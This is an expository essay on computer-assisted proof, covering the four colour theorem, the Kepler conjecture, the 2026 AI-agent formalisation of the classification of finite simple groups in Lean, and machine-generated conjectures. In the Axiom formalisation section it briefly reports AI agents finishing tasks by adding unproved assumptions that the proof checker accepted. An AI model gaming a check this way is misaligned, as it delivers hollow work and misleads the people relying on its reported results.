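In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour proof had changed what a proof is. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, he began with the claim that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable (someone could in principle turn them into formal proofs). Tymoczko thought the 1976 proof was convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, since nobody could work through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust computers, and this trust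 rests on evidence about how machines behave. He concluded that the proof had brought an experiment into mathematics, and that the four colour theorem was the first theorem known from experience (a posteriori) rather than by reasoning alone (a priori).

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the evidence was partly empirical but denied that this was new. A person who does a long multiplication also relies on evidence that she calculates carefully and copies figures correctly. If this makes a theorem empirical, much of mathematics was empirical before anyone used a computer.

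Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A student who can't follow a professor's proof has no reason to call it a new kind of proof, and Teller thought the same applied when no mathematician could follow a computer's proof. The computer has produced an ordinary proof unless it made an error, in which case there is no proof.

Tyler Burge questioned whether relying on a computer makes knowledge empirical. A mathematician has to look at the printout, but Burge thinks perception may only pass on the result, much as memory passes on a line she proved an hour ago. On his view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them, without first having evidence that it is reliable, unless they have a reason to doubt it. This defence fits the 1976 proof poorly, because mathematicians had reasons for doubt, such as possible programming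 errors. Running independent programs was a way to gather evidence that there were no such errors.

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied to Tymoczko in 2007 in light of Gonthier's proof. They separated the search for a proof, which nobody has to trust, from the checking, which is done by a small program that people can understand. They concluded that a proof checked this way justifies belief much as a surveyable one does and can also give a priori knowledge. But the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz thinks that a theorem established only with a computer is known a posteriori, because somebody still has to run the checker on a physical machine. He adds that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

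Tymoczko was right that nobody can survey the calculations, though Gonthier has since shown that the theorem has a formal proof. He was also right that trust in a computer depends on evidence, at least for programs that people have reason to doubt. But it doesn't follow that proof has changed its meaning, because the same kind of evidence supports long calculations by hand and concerns only whether a proof is correct. Tymoczko also used "surveyable" in two senses. The philosopher O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes local surveyability, being able to follow every step, from global surveyability, being able to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four colour proof lacks only local surveyability.

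A computation is more like an experiment when nobody has repeated it. In 1989 Clement Lam and his colleagues finished a search for a projective plane of order 10, an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line contains 11 points and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The search used about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer and found none. According to Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Lam was unwilling to call this a proof and described it as "only an experimental result". *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) notes that other researchers have since confirmed the result with the help of a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions, or proves that there are none.

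### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The question was whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

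The first half has a short certificate, a list of 7,824 colours that anyone can check against the triples. The second half means that no such list can be extended to 7,825. Several triples end in 7,825, including (625, 7800, 7825) and (5180, 5865, 7825). In every valid list up to 7,824, at least one triple ending in 7,825 already has two red numbers and another has two blue ones, so 7,825 can't be either colour. Nobody has a short explanation of why this always happens.

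There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, too many to test one by one. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of selected numbers. A program chose numbers whose colours would force many others. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 has to be blue, which restricts every other triple that contains 5. A separate solver then showed that each case led to a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

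The resulting certificate took up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. The researchers also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others can rebuild the full proof. A person can read only tiny parts of the proof, and *When is a computer proof a proof?* suggests that sampling such parts may help to establish confidence in it. Someone who read a sample would see that certain choices of colour lead to a contradiction, but would learn almost nothing about Pythagorean triples in general and nothing about why the number is 7,825. Mathematicians can use the method for splitting the cases on other problems, but it adds to what they know about searching, not about triples.

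### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pile of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. The American mathematician Thomas Hales proved this in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. Their strategy was partly based on one that László Fejes Tóth had proposed in the 1950s. Fejes Tóth had also later suggested using computers. Hales described the possible arrangements around a sphere as networks. A computer listed the several thousand networks that a denser packing might contain, then ruled them out by calculating bounds on the density. Hales reports that the calculations originally took about 2,000 hours.

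The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked for years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and that they had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales had meanwhile started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which he and more than twenty collaborators finished in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

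The formal proof removed the doubt that remained after the referees' review, and producing it required people to rework the argument. Hales rewrote the proof as a detailed plan for the project, and by 2013 he and others had simplified it so much that the calculations took about 20 hours and needed less than a tenth of the original special-purpose code.

### Understanding the reduction

People devised the main reductions in all these proofs and can explain why the computations, if correct, prove the theorems. For the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken also repaired their proof by replacing configurations that failed, Robertson and colleagues simplified it, and the 2026 team extended it to give a faster method for colouring maps. If understanding a proof means being able to explain, adapt, extend and repair it, mathematicians understand a good deal of this one.

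Appel and Haken recall that by 1975 their discharging program was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies often much cleverer than their own. They later abandoned that program and did the final discharging themselves, so its strategies leave no gap in the published argument.

People can't explain why the computations come out as they do. Edward Swart, who had been close to a proof of his own in 1976, argued that if the four colour proof doesn't explain its theorem, then no proof by cases does, however few cases it has. But in some proofs by cases, such as the proof that n² + 3n is always even, all the cases hold for a common reason. Nobody has found such a reason for the four colour theorem or for the number 7,825.

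Appel and Haken thought the four colour theorem might have no short proof. Edward Moore constructed a map in which the smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12 countries, so any proof by their method needs at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more. A ring of 12 already has 22,144 colourings, so a proof that a person could read would need a new idea.

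## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof no single person holds

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long, and probably nobody has checked every page. People wrote all of it, whereas the four colour proof is too long to read because a computer did part of it.

### Groups and their building blocks

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can end up on top, in any of four positions. These rotations form a group because doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by a rotation in the set.

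This group breaks down into smaller ones. A cube has three axes through the centres of opposite faces, and every rotation permutes them. Four rotations, the identity and a half-turn about each axis, send every axis to itself, though they may flip it end to end. These four form a normal subgroup. The axes can be arranged in six ways, and four rotations produce each arrangement, so the group of 24 breaks down into a group of 4 and a group of 6. These break down in turn into three groups of two elements and one of three. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so it can't break down any further.

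Mathematicians often compare simple groups with prime numbers, because a finite group breaks down into the same simple pieces however one takes it apart. But the pieces don't determine the group. Solomon notes in the 2018 progress report *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that there are billions of different groups with 2¹⁰ elements. All of them break down into the same ten pieces of two elements each.

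According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to this list:

- the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems, often as groups of matrices
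- 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of these families

The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted the Monster in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) points out that such discoveries gave no reason to think the search would ever end. Mathematicians had to construct the groups on the list and also do the much harder work of proving that the list was complete.

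### How the proof works

In 1954 the mathematician Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups by the centralisers of their involutions. An involution is an element, such as a half-turn, that isn't the identity but gives the identity when done twice. Its centraliser consists of all the elements that commute with it, meaning that each gives the same result whether done before or after the involution.

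Brauer's plan required every non-cyclic finite simple group to have an involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that all these groups have an even number of elements. Since 2 divides that number, the theorem that McKay proved by counting lists guarantees an involution.

In the rest of the proof, mathematicians suppose that the list is incomplete and consider the smallest missing group, G, much as Kempe considered the smallest map that needs five colours. The centraliser of an involution in G is smaller than G, so all its simple pieces are on the list. Mathematicians then try to identify G from this centraliser.

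Solomon shows why this can work using the group of invertible 6 × 6 matrices over a finite number system. Let t be the diagonal matrix with entries −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1. A matrix commutes with t exactly when it splits into a 2 × 2 block and a 4 × 4 block. The centraliser of t therefore contains smaller versions of the whole group, and recognising them is a good start on identifying the whole group.

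This fails in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because −1 is then the same as 1 and t is the identity. For groups that behave like matrices over such systems, mathematicians mostly used elements of odd prime order instead of involutions. That method also fails for quasithin groups, which have too few commuting elements of odd order. Small groups were difficult to handle throughout the proof. In the lecture *All About the CFSG*, Solomon (2017) describes one of the main steps as fairly easy except for the small cases, and calls this "a continual refrain" of the whole proof.

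### A hundred authors and a missing case

About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles. Even Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, was unsure exactly when they had finished. His *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* gives the date as the summer of 1980 and credits Solomon with the last piece, "to the extent that I can reconstruct things". At least a thousand pages of the proof had still not appeared in print.

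Daniel Gorenstein, who had set out a 16-step plan for the classification in 1972, announced in 1983 that it was complete. He was mistaken about the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason had written a long but unfinished manuscript about them, which he never published. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that Saunders Mac Lane remarked in passing in 1994 that part of the classification had yet to appear. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith dealt with the quasithin groups in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another case that the proof still overlooked, which Koichiro Harada and Solomon later repaired.

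Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had already decided in 1981 to rewrite the whole proof in one place, because some of the original articles cited unpublished ones. Solomon joined them in 1982. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume of this second-generation proof came out. In 2018 Solomon hoped to finish all twelve volumes by 2023. Ten have appeared so far, and work continues.

The historian Alma Steingart wrote in 2012 that the original proof faced "uninvention". Group theorists had passed on many of their techniques in person, and their articles served partly as shorthand for things they had already explained to one another. The articles would remain in libraries, but once the group theorists were gone, nobody would know which ones to read or how to put them together. Solomon gave his lecture in response to a similar worry. A referee had told a friend of Solomon's that the classification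 would soon be "a mathematical realm that no one understands the proof of", if it wasn't already.

### Who understands the proof?

The referee's answer that no one understands the proof is probably right if understanding it means grasping the reason for every step. Solomon means something weaker, which doesn't require checking every line. In Hamami and Morris's terms, his lecture covers the upper levels of the proof's plan in 25 slides. He can explain why the proof begins with involutions, where that approach fails and what people did instead. That is a good deal of understanding, even though he and Lyons were still finding small gaps in the proof.

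Another answer is that each expert understands a part. This describes the lower branches well, but somebody also has to know that the parts fit together and cover the whole proof. In 1983 Gorenstein thought that someone had dealt with the quasithin groups, but no one had, which suggests that a community can overestimate its understanding as a person can.

Perhaps, then, mathematicians understand the proof collectively. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, draw on Steingart's history to argue that the best account of how the theorem counts as knowledge must be social. Suppose one mathematician has proved a lemma and another has proved that the theorem follows from it. Neither has worked through the whole argument, but each can rely on the other's word, and together they have a complete justification. With a hundred people, the justification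 may be too large for any one of them to hold.

A group could know that the theorem is true without understanding its proof. Suppose 500 referees each check one article line by line and confirm that it correctly uses the results of the others. If they make no mistakes, they could together know that the theorem is true. But none of them has asked why the proof proceeds as it does, and if a lemma turned out to be false, they might have no idea how to replace it. Combining their reports wouldn't reveal the proof's overall plan, because each report only confirms that the steps in one article are valid.

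Real group theorists do much better than these referees. They have closed gaps in the proof and reorganised it for the second generation. If ability is the test of understanding, they understand the classification collectively, though perhaps nobody could pass the test alone. Individuals can grasp the connections between neighbouring parts of the proof, a few, like Solomon, grasp how the largest parts fit together, and members of the community know whom to ask about the rest. This is a reply to a philosopher who thinks that understanding means grasping connections, and who might object that a community has no mind to grasp them with.

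This kind of understanding is fragile. If every expert died tomorrow, the articles and their record of use would survive, so other mathematicians could still cite the theorem with some confidence, but they would find it much harder to repair the proof.

### Two attempts to formalise it

The proof's size also made it hard to formalise. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem alone in Rocq, finishing in 2012. In August 2026 a team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick announced that they had used an AI system called FormaTheoria to formalise the same theorem in Lean and continue as far as the Bender–Suzuki theorem, a result from the early part of the classification. The system produced more than 994,000 lines of code in about seven months.

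Nie and colleagues had to start from books and articles that used different definitions and left assumptions unstated. Lean can't compare a formal statement with the original, so separate AI reviewers did this. In a trial on ten items, only six translations were correct without this review. 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* on 3 September that Yuan Zhou, one of the team, thought a complete formal proof was still very far away.

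Less than eight weeks later, on 26 October, the company Axiom Math released one. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result was 43.1 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million of these came from the FormaTheoria team's project, according to the Chinese news report *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026).

Axiom began with a map of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Early on, agents often completed a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on those assumptions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but finished only one task. Axiom then split the remaining problems into smaller ones and required agents to explain how their partial results would combine to reach the original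 goal.

### The faulty argument and its repair

The agents found many errors in the published literature, most of them misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations that it had to resolve. In one case, a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's volumes on quasithin groups stated that two quantities were always equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 and the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof.

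The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem classifies unbalanced groups. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. G is unbalanced if it has an involution with centraliser C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G). Such odd-sized subgroups make it harder to recognise a group from its centralisers.

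Axiom had followed a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter assumed that, in certain groups, the simple pieces of the centralisers would always belong to the same family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), which is built from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements. This system has a symmetry that fixes only a smaller system of seven elements, much as complex conjugation fixes only the real numbers. The symmetry acts on PSL₂(49) as an involution, and the elements it fixes include a copy of PSL₂(7), which Walter had excluded from that family.

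This broke Walter's argument but did not refute the theorem. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the key idea for another route came from a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. The agents then filled the gap by proving a new result in group theory, "Preservation of simple tops". 机器之心 adds that Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that uses first-generation methods and doesn't need the new result.

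The repair is good evidence of what the agents and the experts each understood. The agents noticed that a step failed, which referees and readers had missed for forty years. They also proved the replacement, which takes more than checking. But Axiom got the approach from two of the original experts, who knew which part of a fifty-year-old theory to try. The community could therefore still repair its proof in 2026, but the people it relied on were veterans of the original project.

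### What the formal proof settled

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel has now checked every logical step. The final proof contains no placeholders for missing arguments and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Mathematicians no longer need to worry that another case has gone missing between two articles, as the quasithin groups did.

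People still have to check that the formal statement matches the classification theorem, and even the statement is enormous. Hales (2018), in *On the statement of the classification of finite simple groups*, recalls that Kevin Buzzard asked mathematicians what they would like to see defined in Lean, and their favourite answer was the statement of this theorem, without any proof. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented a version of the statement that omitted the proofs of the results it needed.

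In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard examined Axiom's statement. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. By 12 November he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

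That evidence rules out some errors better than others. Axiom proved that every finite simple group has the same structure as one of the groups defined in the code. If a faulty definition had left out the Monster, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But an overly broad definition would make the theorem easier to prove. If one of the sixteen families had accidentally included every finite group, the proof would be trivial. Proving that the groups on the list are simple, as the agents did for the Monster, would expose that mistake, but not every overly broad definition.

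A comparison with independently written definitions would also help. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) describes constructions, which don't rely on the classification, of eight families and fifteen sporadic groups. Someone could prove in Lean that these match Axiom's versions, although Höhn's list doesn't yet include the Monster or ten other sporadic groups.

The formal proof does less for understanding. Someone who read one line a second for 40 hours a week would need almost six years to finish it. Axiom has published a map of how the results depend on one another, so a newcomer no longer needs to ask an expert which results a given step uses. This removes part of what Steingart feared, but the map can't replace Solomon's explanation of why anyone would take that step. Axiom also followed the first-generation proof, so its version has largely the same plan.

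The classification shows that there are exactly 26 sporadic groups, but mathematicians have no simple explanation for that number. Even someone who held the whole proof in mind might want to understand more. One of Höhn's aims is to explain why sporadic groups arise at all, and he hopes to find the answer in the codes, lattices and algebras whose symmetries they describe.

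## Conjectures generated by machines

A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes without a proof, so it may turn out to be false. Programs have generated conjectures since the 1950s, mostly by looking for patterns in examples, as people had done long before.

### Two guesses from numbers

Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, called lines. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the four lines he had good measurements of:

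wavelength = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

The formula gives 656.2 nm, the red line, for n = 3 and the other three lines for n = 4, 5 and 6, all to within one part in 40,000. For n = 7 it gives 397.0 nm. Balmer knew of no such line, and supposed that either hydrogen had not been at the right temperature to emit it or his formula did not hold in general. A colleague then told him that others had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet, which the formula also fitted.

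Balmer also guessed that replacing the 4, which is 2², with 3² would give another series of lines. He kept the constant the same, which puts the first line at 833 nm instead of the actual 1,875 nm. Niels Bohr's theory of 1913 explains the difference, but Balmer had died in 1898, as the Linda Hall Library notes. According to Bohr, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n², and the atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower level. A drop to the second level gives a wavelength proportional to 1/(1/4 − 1/n²), which is Balmer's formula. A drop to the third level replaces the 1/4 with 1/9, which also changes the constant. Johannes Rydberg had rewritten the formula in this more general form in 1888, but he had no theory to explain it.

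The other guess concerns the planets. In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius noticed that their distances from the Sun roughly follow the sequence 4, 7, 10, 16, 28, 52, 100, where the Earth's distance is 10. After the 4, each number is 4 plus 3, 6, 12 and so on, doubling each time. No known planet matched the 28. Johann Bode popularised the rule, and two later discoveries fitted it. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at 19.2 times the Earth's distance, where the rule gives 19.6, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap, at 2.77 times. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8. Nobody has found a solid explanation for the rule, which may be a coincidence.

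Titius and Balmer each made a guess that fitted the known data and then fitted new data he had not used. Neither knew which kind of guess he had made.

### Graffiti and the flood of trivial statements

A program that makes conjectures is easy to write. In 1959 the logician Hao Wang wrote one that combined simple logical statements and discarded those that were trivial in certain obvious ways. Larson recounts in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making* that so many passed that Wang had to stop the program, and that he did not pick out any as interesting.

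Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. Larson considers it the first program to make conjectures that mattered to research. Most of its conjectures concern graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of them. Graffiti starts with a table of graphs and their invariants, which are numbers that describe a graph. The independence number, for example, is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. The program generates inequalities of a few simple forms, such as I ≤ J + K, where each letter stands for an invariant, and discards any that are false for a graph in the table. DeLaVina reports in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session. When he found a counterexample to a conjecture, he added it to the table and ran the program again.

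More than half of the early program consisted of filters to remove true but uninteresting statements. One removed any inequality that followed from two others. Another removed a statement about a special class of graphs, such as those without triangles, if it also held for all the other graphs in the table. A third favoured inequalities between quite different invariants, measuring the difference by their distance in a family tree of definitions.

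In the 1990s Fajtlowicz replaced most of this with a single filter, which he called Dalmatian. Larson and Van Cleemput describe it in *Automated Conjecturing I* as two tests. A proposed upper bound must be true for every stored graph, and for at least one of them it must be lower than every bound the program already holds. Suppose the best existing bounds on some invariant are 5 for one graph and 8 for another. The program rejects a new bound that gives 6 and 9, even if it is true, because it improves neither. It keeps a true bound that gives 7 and 7, because 7 improves on 8. Since each conjecture must be the best for some graph, the program never holds more conjectures than graphs.

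Conjectures that pass the filter can still be false. Larson and Van Cleemput used their version of it to look for upper bounds on the domination number, the smallest number of points in a graph such that every other point is joined to at least one of them. The program first produced a well-known bound. After they removed the invariant used in that bound, the program produced three more. Two were already known, and Ryan Pepper refuted the third with a graph of 24 points. When they added his graph, the program produced 14 new conjectures. Stephen Hedetniemi, an expert on domination, found counterexamples to four of them.

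Even so, DeLaVina counts about eighty papers that Graffiti's conjectures inspired, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős and László Lovász. Mathematicians are still settling conjectures from her successor program, Graffiti.pc. In August 2026, Ferudun proved three of them in *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees*. A month later, *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* refuted another with an infinite family of graphs. In 2025, Davila, Brimkov and Pepper reported in *In Reverie Together* that four conjectures from a related program, TxGraffiti, were still open despite extensive effort.

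### The Ramanujan Machine

Formulas for constants such as π and e allow a much stricter test than graphs do, because a computer can calculate both sides to as many digits as anyone wants. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, used this to search for continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside one another without end. One that they found is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

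Their main program generates many continued fractions whose entries follow simple polynomials, calculates each to about ten digits and stores the values in a table. It then calculates many simple expressions in e, such as e/(e − 2), and looks each one up in the table. Whenever it finds a match, it recalculates both sides to more digits. A million fractions and a million expressions make 10¹² possible pairs, but with the table the program needs only two million calculations to find the matches.

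Some matches will be accidents. If a search compares N pairs to d digits and wrong pairs agree only by chance, it should produce about N × 10⁻ᵈ accidental matches. For 10¹² pairs, that is about a hundred accidental matches at ten digits and practically none at fifty. Raayoni and colleagues tested their formulas to as many as 2,000 digits.

The same arithmetic shows why Balmer's fit is stronger evidence than Titius's. Balmer used one measurement to choose his constant, and his formula then matched the other three lines to between four and five digits each, or about 13 digits altogether. He would have had to try trillions of formulas to get such a fit by accident. Titius's rule matched each planet to little more than one digit, and he had several numbers to adjust. The estimate is a good reason to think that Balmer had found something real, though he could not have used it to determine how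 far his formula extended.

It also depends on the assumption that wrong formulas agree only by chance. Jonathan and Peter Borwein published an exception in 1992. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their formula multiplies tanh π (about 0.9963) by n, drops everything after the decimal point and divides by 10ⁿ. The sum of the results agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimal places but is not equal to it. The two agree because tanh π is slightly less than 1, so dropping the decimals leaves n − 1 for every n up to 268, and a sum with n − 1 in every term would be exactly 1/81. The agreement ends at n = 269, where dropping the decimals leaves 267 instead of 268.

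### The Pólya conjecture

Statements about all whole numbers can fail in the same way. In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the statement fails somewhere, and estimated that it does so near 10³⁶¹. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257.

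The hundreds of millions of successes are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each new number changes the lead by only one, so when the odd side is far ahead, the statement must hold for a long stretch. The lead rises and falls in overlapping waves that depend on the logarithm of n. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 900 million is only as long as the range from 900 million to its square. A program that kept every statement true of its stored examples would have kept this one, however fast the computer.

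### What became of the formulas

Mathematicians proved all the formulas in the first version of the Ramanujan Machine paper within a few months. Raayoni and colleagues then searched further and found formulas for other constants, several of which were still unproved in May 2020. *A Formal Proof of a Continued Fraction Conjecture for π* (Wang, 2026) proves a family of the project's continued fractions for −π/4 by deriving them from hypergeometric functions, a large class studied since Gauss.

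Several of the program's formulas for π suggested a more general formula with a variable z, which people then proved for every z. *From Euler to AI* (2025) examines formulas for π from 140 papers and arranges formulas from half of those papers as paths through a shared mathematical structure, a conservative matrix field. A person who knows the structure can see why many formulas that look unrelated give the same number, which computing more digits would not show.

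New formulas are also useful for testing AI. In *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI*, the Ramanujan Machine Group (2026) published some formulas whose proofs it kept encrypted and others that nobody had proved. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), the language models in common use at the time could solve none of the problems from a single prompt, but entrants solved some of them between July and August 2026.

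### Patterns found with machine learning

Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine produce statements that people can read. A neural network may only make good predictions, which leaves people to work out the pattern. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász on knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots with geometric quantities, such as the volume of a certain curved space around the knot, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. Nobody knew of a close connection between the signature and the geometry.

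The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for simple guessing, so the signature and the geometry had to be connected. They then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction, and three mattered most. Lackenby and Juhász combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it differs from twice the signature by at most a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, but the team constructed counterexamples. They added another geometric quantity to the bound and proved the corrected version.

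The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that deep learning played a small part in this result and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. He may be right, but the network did provide evidence that a connection existed and a short list of places to look, while people supplied the formula, the counterexamples and the proof.

The discovery of murmurations in elliptic curves began with a similar puzzle. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. For each prime p, the number aₚ is the difference between the expected and actual number of solutions in arithmetic modulo p. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained programs to predict a curve's rank, a measure of how rich its fractional solutions are, from these numbers. The predictions were very accurate, and the researchers wanted to know why.

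In 2022 Alexey Pozdnyakov, an undergraduate working with them, averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity and plotted the averages against p. The points formed waves that reminded the team of flocks of starlings, and the waves for ranks 0 and 1 moved in opposite directions. Anyone with a table of curves could have drawn this plot decades earlier. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved that the same kind of pattern occurs in modular forms, a larger family of objects, and found a formula for it. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed an explicit formula for elliptic curves, sorted by the size of their coefficients, and supported it with a theorem about a closely related average.

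### Language models and the measurement of interest

Language models can write conjectures directly, in ordinary mathematical language or in Lean. Onda and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, had a model generate 12,289 statements from 40 files of Lean's mathematical library. Lean then checked whether each statement was well formed, whether the library already contained it and whether a standard automatic tactic could prove it. About 3,800 were well formed and too hard for the tactic. This is a low standard for interest, since the tactic can also fail because a statement is false. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system with a similar novelty check, whose prompt allows the model's conjectures to be false. A separate step looks for proofs. In both systems "new" means missing from the library and from the program's earlier output,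 so a theorem from an old textbook could count as new.

Pastorek (2026), in *AutoGraphForge*, measured how well such filters work when they include a list of known results. His generator is a descendant of Graffiti, not a language model, but it runs on a much larger scale. The system tests its conjectures against 348,207 graphs and searches for new counterexamples. It ended with 6,522 conjectures that it had neither refuted nor flagged as known. Pastorek then examined the 100 that were exact for the most graphs. Automatic checks classified 49 as rediscoveries and three as redundant, which left 48 that he did not know to be either trivial or false. Some conjectures that had passed the novelty filter were empty. One kind stated that a graph with a radius below some limit is connected, but the radius is defined only for connected graphs.

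Others try to measure how interesting a conjecture is by what mathematicians choose to prove. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a model reads the part of a paper that comes before a theorem and proposes a conjecture. A language model then grades the conjecture from 0 to 1, partly by comparing it with the theorem that follows. This rewards conjectures that a mathematician would plausibly have made, but a surprising one that proves more fruitful could get a lower grade.

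*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests measures of how interesting a theorem is against the results that mathematicians single out. Measures available in advance did as well as a language-model judge, and the two complemented each other. Judgements of interest largely agreed. Where they differed, they varied by individual author and way of working, not by subfield.

Such measures matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because a program that can generate thousands of statements and settle a good share of them still needs a way to rank them. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the best model settled 147 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, each with a Lean proof of the statement or its negation.

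### Who makes the discovery?

In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for Bruhat intervals with a large value of one particular invariant. A Bruhat interval is the set of permutations lying between two given ones in a certain order. According to Quanta Magazine, the system produced about fifty lines of code, and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of objects being permuted was a power of 2. The group found that the intervals in this case formed hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube, which nobody had asked the system to look for. Geordie Williamson said that the structure had been in front of mathematicians for fifty years.

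AlphaEvolve found the intervals, but the mathematicians discovered that they were hypercubes, because they recognised a structure that the scorer did not measure. Someone can discover a result without knowing why it is true, as Balmer did with his formula, but Balmer did know what question his formula answered. A program that outputs a true inequality unconnected to any question has done less than Balmer, even if the inequality later proves important.

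Larson would give Graffiti more credit. He defines a research conjecture as a new statement whose truth or falsity would help to answer questions that mathematicians already have. This definition doesn't require the generator to know those questions. Graffiti's conjectures meet it because Fajtlowicz chose to store invariants that mathematicians wanted bounds for, so their importance is partly due to him.

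The person who picks out a machine's conjecture may not know why it matters. Fajtlowicz explained that he did not announce more of Graffiti's conjectures partly because he couldn't estimate their value. Some of those he did announce became important only when other people connected them with their own work. Credit for such a discovery should be shared among the program, the person who published its output and the readers who saw a use for it.

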